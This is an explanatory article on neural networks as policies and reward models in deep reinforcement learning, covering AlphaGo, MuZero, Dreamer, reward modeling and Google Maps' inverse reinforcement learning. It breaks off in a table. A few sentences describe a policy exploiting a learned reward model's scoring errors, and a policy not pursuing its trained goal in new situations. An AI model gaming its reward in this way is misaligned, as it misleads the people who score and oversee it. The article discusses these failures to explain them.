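# Neural networks as policies and as reward models in deep reinforcement learning

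## What a policy and a reward model each do

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and training adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward over time. Deep reinforcement learning uses neural networks, which let the agent work from raw inputs such as camera images or text. A neural network in such a system can serve as a policy, which chooses the actions, or as a reward model, which scores the results. Researchers have mostly trained policies and taken the score from elsewhere. The simplest explanation is that a score was already available.

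### The loop and the return

At each step, the agent is in a state, a complete description of its situation, and takes an action. The environment changes in response (a transition) and returns a reward. This repeats until the episode ends, for example when a game is over. Often the agent sees only part of the state, called an observation, as a robot does through its camera. Nobody tells the agent which action was right. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaeger and Geiger, 2023) contrasts this with supervised learning, where a network learns from a fixed set of labeled examples. In reinforcement learning, the agent usually gathers its own training data by exploring, so the data depend on its current behavior.

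Suppose an agent starts in cell 1 of a corridor of four cells in a row. It can step left, right or sideways. Walls surround the corridor, so a sideways step leaves the agent where it was. Entering cell 4, the goal, gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Every other move gives a reward of 0.

The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, usually with a discount on later ones. With r₀ for the first reward, r₁ for the next and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, it is

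G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The direct route through the corridor takes three moves and earns 0, 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, the return is 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 1 = 0.81. An agent that wastes two moves on the way gets 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. This calculation follows OpenAI's introductory tutorial *Part 1*, which does not discount the first reward. Some authors apply the discount once for every move, which would reduce the direct route's return to 0.729 but still leave it the best route.

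Discounting keeps the sum finite when an episode could go on forever, and it favors agents that reach the goal sooner. Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also interprets a discount factor of γ as assuming a 1 − γ chance that the interaction ends at each step. With γ = 0.9, the agent in effect plans for about ten steps.

Environments and policies can both involve chance, so the agent should follow the policy π that maximizes the expected return, J(π) = E[G]. This is the average return over possible outcomes when π chooses the actions. Nothing in the corridor is random, so walking straight to the goal from cell 1 always gives a return of 0.81, and no policy has a higher expected return.

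### Four functions

A policy maps what the agent observes to an action, or to probabilities over actions. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of their reinforcement learning textbook, Sutton and Barto call the policy the core of the agent because it "alone is sufficient to determine behavior". When the agent chooses from a short list of actions, the last layer of a policy network produces one number per action, and the softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities. For a robot whose joints can move by any amount, the network typically produces the average of a bell curve, and the agent draws its movement from that curve.

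A reward function assigns a number to a state, an action or a whole episode according to how good it is for the task. It need not be a neural network, or even a formula. Jaeger and Geiger give the example of a program's running time, which an engineer can measure but cannot work out mathematically. Many reward functions consist of a few handwritten terms. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes the reward function for a popular simulated walking task, which combines credit for survival and forward movement with a penalty for control effort.

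A reward model is a reward function learned from data, usually a neural network. Reward functions are easy to confuse with value functions because both assign numbers to states. A reward concerns the present step, whereas a value function estimates the return to expect from a state, or from an action taken in a state, including rewards from later steps.

| | What goes in | What comes out | What trains it | Needed after training? |
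|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | A state or observation | An action, or probabilities over actions | Rewards from the agent's own attempts, or demonstrations (recorded examples of someone doing the task) | Yes, it does the acting |
| Reward function | A state, action or episode | A number for how good it is | Nothing, if a person writes it or the rules of a game fix it | No, unless the agent plans with it |
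| Reward model | A state, action or episode | An estimate of that number | Recorded rewards, demonstrations, examples of goals, or human comparisons | Often not, but some systems keep it to rank outputs or to plan |
| Value function | A state, or a state and an action | The expected return from there | Rewards that followed earlier visits | Only if the agent chooses by comparing values |

For the corridor, every one of these functions fits in a single row:

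| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for entering | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Policy | right | right | right | none (episode over) |
| Value under this policy | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |

Entering cell 3 gives the agent no reward, but cell 3 has a value of 1 because the goal is one move away. Cell 4 has a value of 0 because the agent collects the reward on arrival and nothing follows.

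The last column of the larger table leaves out some variation. A reward model for a chatbot can be used only during training, after which the company deploys the policy alone. But *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) also lists uses after training, such as ranking several responses that a language model has written to the same prompt. A value function can even replace a separate policy, because an agent with a value for each action can take the action with the highest value. The policy is then implicit in the values.

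### Moving the goal and blocking the way

Suppose someone moves the goal from cell 4 to cell 1. In the reward rule, "entering cell 4 gives a reward of 1", only the cell number changes. More of the policy has to change. Cells 2 and 3 both switch from "right" to "left", and cell 4, which needed no action before, now needs one. If the goal moved from one end of a 100-cell corridor to the other, the rule would still change in one place, while 98 entries of the policy would flip.

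A designer who expects the goal to change can avoid this problem with a goal-conditioned policy, a network that takes the goal as an extra input. But the policy has to learn about many goals in advance, and someone still has to specify the goal.

Now suppose the goal is back in cell 4, a crate blocks cell 3, and a side room with doors to cells 2 and 4 gives the agent a way around. The old policy takes the agent to cell 2 and then pushes it against the crate forever, for a return of 0. A better policy moves the agent sideways from cell 2 into the side room and then right into cell 4, reaching the goal in three moves for the same return as before, 0.81. The reward rule has not changed. It covers the side room, which did not exist when the designer wrote the rule, because entering anything other than cell 4 gives a reward of 0.

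Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a reward function from demonstrations, as Google Maps did from drivers' routes. One reason to do this, according to *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), is that rewards carry over to new conditions better than policies do. Even a small change in the environment, such as noisier transitions, is likely to make a learned policy unusable.

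The corridor example makes this argument look stronger than it is, because its reward is correct by definition. A learned reward may be wrong in ways that don't show until conditions change. Someone who watches the agent walk right three times could conclude that cell 4 gives a reward of 1, or equally that every action except "right" gives a reward of −1. Both rewards make walking right the best behavior in the open corridor, but with the crate in place, the second makes pushing against the crate the best behavior. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that for a wide class of methods, no guarantee of transfer is possible, even between environments with nearly the same transitions.

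### From a reward to an action

The drawback of the reward function's compactness is that it specifies the whole task without showing which action to take. In cell 2 of the open corridor, the reward is 0 whether the agent moves left, right or sideways. Finding a reason to go right requires working out what comes later.

A planner can do it if it has a map of the transitions. Begin with a value of 0 for every cell, then repeatedly update each cell s with the rule

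V(s) = max over actions a of [ R(s, a) + γV(s′) ]

where s′ is the cell that the action leads to. This is Bellman's equation for the case without chance. On the first pass cell 3 gets a value of 1, because stepping right from it pays 1. On the second pass cell 2 gets 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and on the third cell 1 gets 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The tie in cell 2 is now gone. Going right is worth 0.9, a sideways step 0.81 (the agent is still in cell 2, one move later) and going left 0.729.

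This procedure, dynamic programming, needs known transitions and a table small enough to fill in, and real problems seldom have either. One option is to learn the transitions. In the experiments of *Neural Network Dynamics for Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning with Model-Free Fine-Tuning* (2017), a network learned to predict the next state, and the system searched for actions with high predicted reward. The researchers assumed access to the reward function, which the system used whenever it planned an action.

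The other way to get actions from a reward is to learn by trial and error, without a model of the environment. Policy-gradient methods do this by raising the probability of actions that led to high returns. AlphaGo used one with a reward fixed by the rules of Go. A trained policy network computes an action in one forward pass, but a trained reward model still requires planning or learning to choose actions. Anyone who trains a reward model therefore has more work to do afterwards, which normally includes training a policy.

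### Two things with the same name

The literature uses "reward model" in two senses, for different purposes. One is a network that predicts a reward the environment already provides. Sutton and Barto describe this kind of prediction when they say that a model of the environment might predict the next state and the next reward.

*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes Dreamer, a system that uses both a policy and a reward predictor. While Dreamer plays, it records its observations, actions and rewards. A world model learns from these records to predict future states, and the part of it called the reward predictor learns to predict rewards. Two other networks, an actor (the policy) and a critic (a value function), then train on sequences predicted by the world model. The predicted rewards let the actor practice without acting in the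 real environment. When Dreamer does act in the real environment, it samples actions from the actor alone, without planning ahead, so the reward predictor plays no part in the choice.

Dreamer mastered more than 150 tasks with one configuration and was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch, without human data. Its reward predictor helped it practice with less interaction with the environments. The environments' own rewards, not the predictor, defined success.

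In its other meaning, a reward model is a network that stands in for a reward nobody can write as a formula, such as how helpful an answer is or how tidy a room looks. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), Leike, Krueger and colleagues proposed training a reward model on a user's feedback and then training a policy to score well on it. They describe this as separating the "What?" from the "How?". OpenAI followed this pattern with its language model InstructGPT, using a reward model trained on human comparisons of answers.

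The proposal assumes, as Leike and colleagues state, that for many tasks judging an outcome is easier than producing the right behavior. They acknowledge that this can fail, for instance on yes-or-no questions, where checking an answer may be as hard as finding it. Where the assumption holds, people can supervise work they could not do themselves. A deep reinforcement learning agent can take weeks of real-time play to learn a single Atari game, far too much for a person to score move by move, but people need to judge only a sample of the play because a reward model trained on those judgments can score the rest.

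Engineers can measure the errors of Dreamer's reward predictor by comparing its predictions with the true reward at every recorded step. Most of the hard questions about reward models concern those that stand in for human judgment, which have no true reward to compare against. To check one of these, engineers can only collect more judgments, or train a policy on it and see whether people like the result.

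Yu and colleagues use "reward model" even more loosely, for any reward function, including a handwritten one. A count of papers on "reward models" may therefore include some with no learned reward.

### Where the attention goes

The way researchers set up their experiments supports the claim that policies are the usual focus. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski et al., 2024) describes a widely used standard interface between learning algorithms and environments. Its central operation, "step", takes an action and returns a new observation and a reward. The environment's builder supplies the reward function, so a researcher who brings an algorithm never has to think about where the reward comes from.

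Newer environments follow the same pattern. *VisGym* (2026), a collection for agents that work with both images and text, returns a reward of 0 at every step until the episode ends, then computes a final score from the state of the environment. Leike and colleagues point out that games need even less preparation, because Atari games come with a score and board games have a winner.

Once the reward is specified, the agent still has to learn how to obtain it. Murphy's overview includes a table that lists eight popular families of methods and the functions each one learns. Five learn a policy, most of them along with some form of value function. Two learn only action values, and their policy is to choose the action with the highest value. One learns the environment's transitions. No row lists a reward model, although Murphy's text does mention learning the reward along with the transitions,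 as Dreamer does. The table is weak evidence about how researchers divide their time, but it does show that the standard methods treat the reward as given.

Yu and colleagues write that rewards are "typically predefined in research environments" but often absent or hard to specify in real applications, and that a significant portion of modern research now goes into extracting them from human or machine feedback. Their survey appeared in 2025, as did one by Zhong and colleagues on reward models for language models. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey that followed in October, largely leaves out specialized reward models for robots. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), which was out by November 2026, covers these and cites work on rewards learned from video prediction and from touch. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based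 LLM Reasoning* (2026) draws on more than 250 papers on language-model reasoning alone, though some are more about training with a reward than about the reward itself.

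## AlphaGo learned a policy from a reward fixed by the rules of Go

AlphaGo, a Go program from Google DeepMind, uses the standard arrangement in deep reinforcement learning, in which a fixed rule supplies the reward and neural networks learn to maximize it. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 board, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) set the reward to 0 for every move before the end of the game, then +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

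In principle, that rule is enough for perfect play. A planner could work backward from finished games, as in the corridor, until every position had its true value. Go is far too big for this, because about 250 legal moves per position and about 150 moves per game give roughly 10³⁶⁰ possible sequences of moves. AlphaGo's networks reduce the search. A policy network selects the few moves worth considering, and a value network estimates a position's value without playing on to the end.

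### Copying people, then playing to win

Training began with behavioral cloning, which uses supervised learning to make a policy copy the actions in demonstrations. The demonstrations were about 30 million positions from games between strong amateurs on an online Go server. For each position, training raised the probability that the 13-layer policy network gave to the human's move. On positions outside the training set, the network's first choice matched the human's move 57.0% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier result from another group.

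A policy trained this way gets as much credit for matching a player's mistake as for matching a brilliant move. The second stage changed the goal from predicting human moves to winning games. A copy of the network played against earlier versions of itself, and training adjusted it according to who won. Silver and colleagues chose the opponents at random from these versions so that the network would not learn to beat only the latest one. This stage took one day on 50 graphics processors and used about 1.3 million games.

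The self-play policy won more than 80% of its games against the supervised policy it started from. It also won 85% against Pachi, then the strongest open-source Go program, although Pachi simulated 100,000 continuations per move and the policy did not look ahead. An earlier network trained only to copy human moves won 11% of its games against Pachi.

### The policy gradient

The self-play stage used REINFORCE, a method that adjusts a network's weights in the direction that raises the expected reward. Williams (1992) introduced it in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* for networks that choose at random among their outputs.

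Take a policy that makes a single choice. Its expected reward is J = Σ π(a)R(a), summed over the actions a, where π(a) is the probability of an action and R(a) its reward. Write ∇ for the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights increases a quantity fastest. The rewards do not depend on the weights, so

∇J = Σ R(a) ∇π(a) = Σ π(a) R(a) ∇log π(a) = E[ R(a) ∇log π(a) ]

The middle step uses the identity ∇log π = ∇π / π to turn the sum into an average over actions sampled from the policy. An agent can estimate this average by acting and observing the results.

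An episode with many steps works the same way. Its probability is a product of the policy's probabilities for the actions and the environment's probabilities for the transitions. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, and the transition terms disappear from the gradient because the policy's weights have no effect on them:

∇J = E[ G Σ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

Here G is the return and the sum runs over the steps t. The agent therefore needs no formula for how the environment works.

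REINFORCE also needs no formula for the reward, because the reward only multiplies the gradient. Supervised learning has to follow the loss back through the network's output, which requires a slope. The result of a Go game has no useful slope, since it jumps from −1 to +1 and is flat everywhere else. Jaeger and Geiger point out that such a step function gives an optimizer neither a direction nor a size for its next step. REINFORCE avoids this problem by trying actions and comparing the rewards they receive. Those rewards can come from a rule, a measuring instrument, a person or a learned reward model.

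One update by hand shows the mechanism. Suppose a policy has two actions, each with probability 0.5, because the network's raw scores for them (the logits) are both 0. The agent draws the first action and receives a reward of 1. For a softmax policy, the gradient of log π for the chosen action is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 on its own logit and −0.5 on the other. With a step size of 1, the logits become 0.5 and −0.5, and the new probability of the first action is

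e^0.5 / (e^0.5 + e^−0.5) ≈ 0.73

A reward of −1 would have lowered the probability to about 0.27, and a reward of 0 would have left it at 0.5. AlphaGo's training applied this kind of update to whole games, making every move the policy played more likely if it won the game and less likely if it lost.

### Actor and critic

This treatment of whole games is crude. Jaeger and Geiger describe a chess policy that plays a perfect opening, blunders in the middle game and loses. REINFORCE then makes the opening moves less likely along with the blunder. The errors average out over enough games, but the estimates are noisy and learning is slow.

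A common remedy is to subtract a baseline, usually an estimate of the expected return from the current state. In the two-action example, if a value function had predicted a return of 0.5, the update would use 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 instead of the full reward, and the probability would rise only to about 0.62. If it had predicted 1, the probability would not change, since the result was no better than expected. Subtracting a baseline b does not change the average gradient, because E[b ∇log π(a)] = b Σ ∇π(a), which is 0 since the probabilities always sum to 1.

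When the baseline is a value function, the policy is the actor and the value function is the critic, as in Dreamer. Silver and colleagues first ran AlphaGo's self-play stage with a baseline of 0, then ran it again with the value network as the baseline, which improved performance slightly.

The value network was more important for judging positions during play. The researchers trained it to predict the final result, +1 or −1, of games that the self-play policy played against itself. They had first tried complete human games, but successive positions in a game differ by a single stone and share the same result, so the network memorized games instead of learning to judge positions. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. The researchers then generated 30 million new games and took one position from each, which brought the errors to 0.226 and 0.234. A single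 pass through this network was nearly as accurate as playing a position out many times with the self-play policy, and needed 15,000 times less computation.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) lists confusing reward with value as the first of several practical pitfalls. In AlphaGo, the value network predicts the result of a game, whereas the rules define what counts as a good result. If the network gives a lost position a value of 0.9 and the player goes on to lose, the reward is −1 and the next round of training corrects the value. Nothing in the system could correct a flawed scoring rule in the same way, so AlphaGo would learn to play a different game well.

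The value of a position also depends on who is playing. A position that Black can win only by finding ten difficult moves in a row is good for an expert and bad for a beginner, though the scoring rule is the same for both. AlphaGo, for example, played better with a value function based on the self-play policy than with one based on the supervised policy, even though both functions predicted the same reward.

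### How AlphaGo chose a move

The finished program combined its networks in a tree search. For each move it had to make, it repeated four steps many times:

1. Starting from the current position, follow the moves with the highest sum of Q and a bonus. Q is the average evaluation of a move so far. The bonus is proportional to P / (1 + N), where P is the policy network's probability for the move and N is the number of earlier visits.
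2. On reaching a position that is new to the tree, run the policy network once to get P for each legal move there.
3. Score the new position by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of one quick game played to the end. A much simpler policy plays that game, taking 2 microseconds per move where the policy network takes 3 milliseconds.
4. Update Q and N for every move along the path.

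AlphaGo then played the move it had visited most. The probabilities P came from the supervised policy, although the self-play policy was the stronger player. Silver and colleagues suggest that people consider a varied set of promising moves, which is useful in a search, while reinforcement learning concentrates on a single best move. The self-play policy instead played the games from which the value network learned.

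The researchers also measured how much each part contributed to AlphaGo's playing strength. On their Elo scale, a 230-point lead corresponds to winning about 79% of games.

| Version of AlphaGo (single machine) | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Full program | 2,890 |
| Without the value network | 2,416 |
| Without the quick games | 2,177 |
| With a simple pattern-based policy in place of the policy network | 2,077 |
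| Policy network alone, no search | 1,517 |

Removing the policy network weakened AlphaGo more than removing the value network did, but the policy network without any search was weaker still. A version of AlphaGo running on many machines beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 in October 2015, the first time a program had beaten a professional at full-sized Go without a handicap. A later version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016.

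### AlphaGo Zero learned from the rules alone

AlphaGo Zero dropped the human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, started from random weights and used one network with two outputs: move probabilities p and a value v. The program played against itself, running a search before every move. The search usually found better moves than the network's first instinct, so its results could serve as training targets. With q for the probabilities that the search gave to the moves and z for the final result, training minimized

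(z − v)² − Σ q(a) log p(a)

plus a small penalty on large weights. The first term teaches the network to predict the winner, and the second to choose what the search would have chosen. There is no REINFORCE step. The policy learns by imitation, as in AlphaGo's first stage, except that it imitates its own search. The reward reaches the policy indirectly, because the results shape the values and the values guide the search.

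After three days and 4.9 million games of self-play, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. For comparison, the researchers trained the same kind of network on human games. That network predicted human moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within the first 24 hours of training. Accuracy at predicting expert moves was a poor guide to playing strength once a program could learn from winning and losing its own games.

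### MuZero and Dreamer predict the reward they are given

AlphaGo Zero still needed the rules to know which position each move would lead to. MuZero, by Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, learned a substitute. One part of its network turns the board or screen into a list of numbers, the hidden state. Another takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the next hidden state and the immediate reward. A third predicts a policy and a value from each hidden state. The search can then look ahead entirely inside the network. Two imagined steps, with predicted rewards r₁ and r₂ and a predicted value v at the end, have an estimated return of

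r₁ + γr₂ + γ²v

MuZero is trained to predict the rewards that the game gives, such as the points scored by a move in an Atari game. Board games give no reward until the last move, so there MuZero depends almost entirely on its predicted value. It matched AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero that was given the rules of Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess). On 57 Atari games, MuZero set new records for both the mean and the median score.

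MuZero had no advance information about how moves change the board, but the environment still supplied the winner of each game, so saying that it learned "without the rules" can mislead. Its reward predictor is a reward model only in the first of the two senses described earlier, because it copies a signal that already exists.

MuZero uses predicted rewards to guide a search, whereas Dreamer uses them to train its actor. *Dream to Control* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2019) introduced the first version of Dreamer. Because the predicted states, rewards and values all came from neural networks, which are differentiable, training could follow the gradient from the predicted return back through each imagined state to the actions. REINFORCE cannot do this with a real game. A learned reward is useful here even though the true reward is available, because the true reward may not be differentiable.

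The same experiments give a rough comparison between planning with a reward and learning a policy from it. PlaNet, an earlier system, had the same kind of world model but searched for good actions at every step. On 20 simulated control tasks, Dreamer averaged 823 points after 5 million steps and PlaNet 332. Part of the gap may be because Dreamer, unlike PlaNet, had a value function that accounts for rewards beyond the imagined sequence.

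The 2023 version of Dreamer returned to REINFORCE to train its actor. It predicts 16 steps ahead and uses the critic to estimate rewards beyond that. Prediction errors can mislead a policy, and Dreamer has two fixes for this, both of which depend on having a true reward. Hafner and colleagues found that reward predictors with random starting weights could predict large rewards that did not exist, which delayed learning, so they made the initial predictions zero. They also trained the critic partly on recorded rewards from the real environment, to help on tasks where rewards are hard to predict.

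The policy also cannot raise its score by changing the predictor. *Dream to Control* keeps the world model fixed while the policy trains, and so does *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020), which describes the second version of Dreamer.

### Why the policy got the attention

The reward in Go was easy to compute because a short program can score a finished game exactly and gives the same answer every time. The value network's training set alone needed 30 million results, which would have taken a person 57 years of nonstop work at one minute per game. Replacing the rule with a learned reward model would have added computation and introduced scoring errors, and a policy trained to win might have learned to reach the positions that the model scored incorrectly.

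Silver and colleagues still had to choose which scoring rules to use. Human players often stop before they have settled every boundary and agree on the score, which a program cannot do. The researchers therefore trained AlphaGo Zero with a version of the rules that gives a definite score to any final position, and used ordinary Chinese rules for its matches. They let the program resign hopeless training games to save time, so a predicted result replaced the real one in those games. To check the predictions, they had the program play 10% of the games to the end, and they kept the share of wrongly resigned games below 5%.

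Another reason to concentrate on the policy is that it chooses the actions. Dreamer draws each action from its actor, and MuZero played Atari well when it took moves straight from its policy network. In Go, the choice of move also depends on search, and AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without. The scoring rule does little during play in any of these systems, since it applies only to finished games. It has already shaped the networks during training, although good results in training do not guarantee that a policy will pursue the same goal in new situations, as later experiments with the video game CoinRun showed.

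Benchmarks also encourage researchers to focus on the policy. Win rates, Elo ratings and Atari scores all measure how well a system plays, so they rise as soon as the policy improves. Learning a copy of the reward raises them only if it leads to better play.

When no rule defines success, the policy still has to choose actions, but the other two reasons no longer hold. Someone has to collect judgments, each of which takes time, or build a substitute for them. The benchmark also loses its automatic score. If researchers score policies with the same learned reward they used in training, a policy that exploits that reward's errors will look like an improvement. Self-play also lacks a rule for deciding the winner, even though a language model can write two competing essays as easily as AlphaGo can play both colors.

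The policy gradient works the same way when the reward comes from something other than the rules of a game, because the reward only has to be a number. OpenAI trained InstructGPT with PPO, a later policy-gradient method, using rewards from a learned model. Developers of reasoning models use a related method, GRPO, with rewards from automatic checkers.

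## Google Maps inferred a reward function from drivers' routes

AlphaGo had an exact reward, but Go has too many possible continuations to plan to the end of the game. Recommending a driving route is the opposite problem, because a standard search quickly finds the route with the highest total reward once every road has one, but nobody can say exactly what those rewards should be. Drivers weigh travel time against tolls, hills, road surface, safety and scenery, and the best evidence of how they do it is where they drive. Google Maps used inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to infer a reward function from trips people had already made.

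### From behavior back to a reward

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, set out the problem precisely: given optimal behavior, find a reward that it maximizes.

Suppose an observer knows an agent's whole policy, which takes action a* in state s. A reward function explains the policy if, in every state,

Q(s, a*) ≥ Q(s, a) for every other action a

Here Q(s, a) is the return from taking action a once and then following the observed policy. Each comparison rules out some rewards, but many satisfy all of them. If the reward is 0 everywhere, every Q is 0 and every comparison is a tie, so the zero reward is consistent with any behavior. Doubling a reward that fits also gives one that fits. The observer already knows the complete policy, so watching the agent for longer would not rule out any more rewards.

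A problem like this, with more than one solution, is called ill-posed. Ng and Russell suggested picking the reward that best separates the observed policy from worse ones, which a computer can do efficiently. This excludes the zero reward, but it is only a rule of thumb, because the agent's true reward may not be the one that separates the policies most.

### Matching the expert's totals

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to copy an expert without knowing the true reward. Both of them could drive, they wrote, but they did not believe they could specify a reward function for "driving well". They assumed only that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as which lane the car is in and whether it has just hit another car:

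R(s) = w · φ(s)

where φ is the list of features and w the list of unknown weights. A policy's expected return is then w · μ, where μ lists the discounted total of each feature that the policy collects on average. If a learner has the same totals as the expert, it gets the same return whatever the weights are. If the totals differ by a distance of at most ε, so do the returns, provided the sizes of the weights add up to no more than 1.

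The algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Find the weights that give the expert the largest lead over every policy found so far.
2. Stop if the lead is at most ε.
3. Otherwise, compute the best policy for those weights, add it to the collection and go back to step 1.

One of the two researchers drove for two minutes in each of five styles on a simulated highway. For a considerate style, the algorithm gave collisions a weight of −0.077. For a style in which the researcher tried to hit as many cars as possible, the weight was +0.234. In that style, the researcher was in a collision 11.7% of the time, and the learned policy was in one 13.3% of the time.

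Abbeel and Ng point out that the guarantee covers the behavior, not the reward weights. That is enough to imitate a driver on one highway, but a route planner needs the reward itself because it has to handle trips that nobody demonstrated.

Matching totals also does not fully determine the behavior. Real drivers are inconsistent, so often only a mixture of policies can match the totals of their trips, and many different mixtures match them equally well.

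### A probability for every route

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, chose among these possibilities by taking the probability distribution over routes that has the highest entropy, −Σ P log P, while still reproducing the drivers' feature totals. This is the most even distribution that the totals allow, so it adds no preference that the data do not require.

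The formula follows in a few lines. Let f be the list of a route's features, added up over its roads, and f̃ the average of f over the demonstrated routes. The task is to maximize the entropy subject to Σ P f = f̃ and Σ P = 1. Give the first constraint a list of multipliers θ and the second a multiplier λ, and set the derivative for each route's probability to 0:

−log P − 1 + θ · f + λ = 0

Solving for P gives

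P = exp(θ · f) / Z

where Z is the sum of exp(θ · f) over all routes. The multipliers θ turn out to be the reward weights, and θ · f is the route's total reward. A route's probability is therefore proportional to the exponential of its reward.

Suppose three routes lead from home to work, with rewards of −1, −2 and −3. The exponentials of these rewards are about 0.368, 0.135 and 0.050, and dividing each by their sum, 0.553, gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A driver who takes the route with the lowest reward does not contradict the model, because the model gives that choice a probability of about one in eleven.

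The two simplest ambiguities are now gone. A reward of 0 everywhere makes all three routes equally likely, so it fits only drivers who choose at random. Doubling the costs to 2, 4 and 6 raises the first route's probability to 0.87, so the size of the reward reflects how consistent drivers are.

Some ambiguity about the reward remains. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch studied agents that choose at random in a similar way. They showed that an observer can recover the reward up to a constant by watching the agent under two different discount factors, or in environments that differ enough.

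To fit the weights, training raises the probability of the routes that drivers took. The average log probability of those routes is θ · f̃ − log Z, and its gradient is

f̃ − Σ P f

The gradient is the observed feature counts minus the expected counts under the model. If the costs in the example are lengths in kilometers, with a weight of −1, the expected average trip is 0.67 × 1 + 0.24 × 2 + 0.09 × 3 ≈ 1.42 km. If six of ten drivers take the first route, two the second and two the third, the observed average is 1.6 km. The gradient is then 0.18, and a step size of 1 moves the weight from −1 to −0.82. The expected average rises to about 1.51 km, and further steps bring it closer to 1.6 km.

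Length alone cannot explain why the third route attracted as many drivers as the second. If the third route avoids a steep hill, the model needs a feature for hills. A neural network can replace the weighted sum. Training then compares the observed and expected traffic on each road and adjusts the network to raise or lower that road's reward.

### Planning at every step of training

IRL takes a lot of computation because of the expected counts. Any change to the reward alters the probability of every route, so the learner has to recompute where drivers would go. With three routes this takes one line of arithmetic, but a city has far too many routes to list.

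Ziebart and colleagues used two passes over the road network instead. The backward pass starts at the destination and computes a value for each road s:

V(s) = log Σ exp( r(s, a) + V(s′) )

The sum runs over the possible turns a, and s′ is the road that each turn leads to. The equation resembles the Bellman equation used for the corridor, but replaces the maximum with a softer operation that gives some credit to every option. At the start of the three-route example, the value is log 0.553 ≈ −0.59, a little better than the −1 of the best route alone. The values give a probability for each turn. The forward pass then uses these probabilities to add up the chance that a driver starting at the origin reaches each road.

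Most IRL methods have this structure. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti et al., 2026) still describes IRL as ill-posed and most of its algorithms as alternating between two coupled steps. In the maximum-entropy method, one step changes the reward and the other plans with it. AlphaGo's self-play stage had to learn good behavior for only one reward, whereas an IRL learner has to predict behavior for every reward it tries.

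Ziebart and colleagues tested their method on 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, whose GPS records covered more than 100,000 miles. The road network had over 300,000 segments, and the researchers described each route with 22 features, including miles by road type and numbers of left and right turns. To save time, they compared each trip only with a fixed set of reasonably good routes. On 7,403 new trips, the predicted route covered at least 90% of the driver's route by distance in 53.0% of cases, compared with 43.1% for a model that predicted the fastest route.

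### Scaling up to the world's roads

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, Abueg and colleagues, 2024) uses a road network with about 200 million states, roughly 600 times as many as the Pittsburgh network. Each state is a road segment, each action is a turn onto the next segment, and the trip ends at the destination. The reward depends on features such as predicted travel time, distance, surface, speed limit and road type. All rewards are zero or negative, so driving in circles can't increase the total reward.

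The demonstrations were de-identified trips by people using the app's navigation, recorded over two weeks. The researchers removed trips with loops, poor GPS data or unusual length, and split the rest by date into training and evaluation sets. Training used 110 million routes and validation 10 million. The average drive was 9.7 km long and crossed about 100 road segments.

Drivers who have navigation switched on have already seen a suggested route, and some follow it, so their trips partly reflect Google's earlier advice. This probably favored the existing system in the comparisons.

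A single planning problem of this size would not fit in the memory of the processors used for training, so Barnes and colleagues divided the world into regions and trained a separate reward model, which they call an expert, for each one. Every trip belonged to exactly one region. Barnes (2023) explains in *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* that the regions could not be much smaller than a metropolitan area, because training has to consider all the reasonable routes between a trip's two ends. They also simplified each region's map, for example by merging a segment that has only one exit with the segment after it. This made training 2.7 times as fast with almost no effect on accuracy.

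A learned reward that works for any destination within one city may work less well in another. In Syracuse, New York, the regional expert trained on Barcelona was 9.1% less accurate than the local one. Most other swaps among five cities also reduced accuracy, although the experts from Nottingham and Strasbourg were slightly more accurate in Barcelona than Barcelona's own.

### Ten careful turns, then the best route

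Even within one region, the maximum-entropy method was slow. Barnes and colleagues noticed that older IRL algorithms differ in how far ahead they treat a driver's choices as uncertain. Their algorithm, Receding Horizon Inverse Planning (RHIP), makes this distance adjustable. For the first H turns, it considers all the ways a driver might go. After that, it assumes the driver follows the single best route, which Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard search method, can find exactly and with little computation.

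| Horizon H | Equivalent method | Assumption about drivers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Maximum margin planning | They take the best route |
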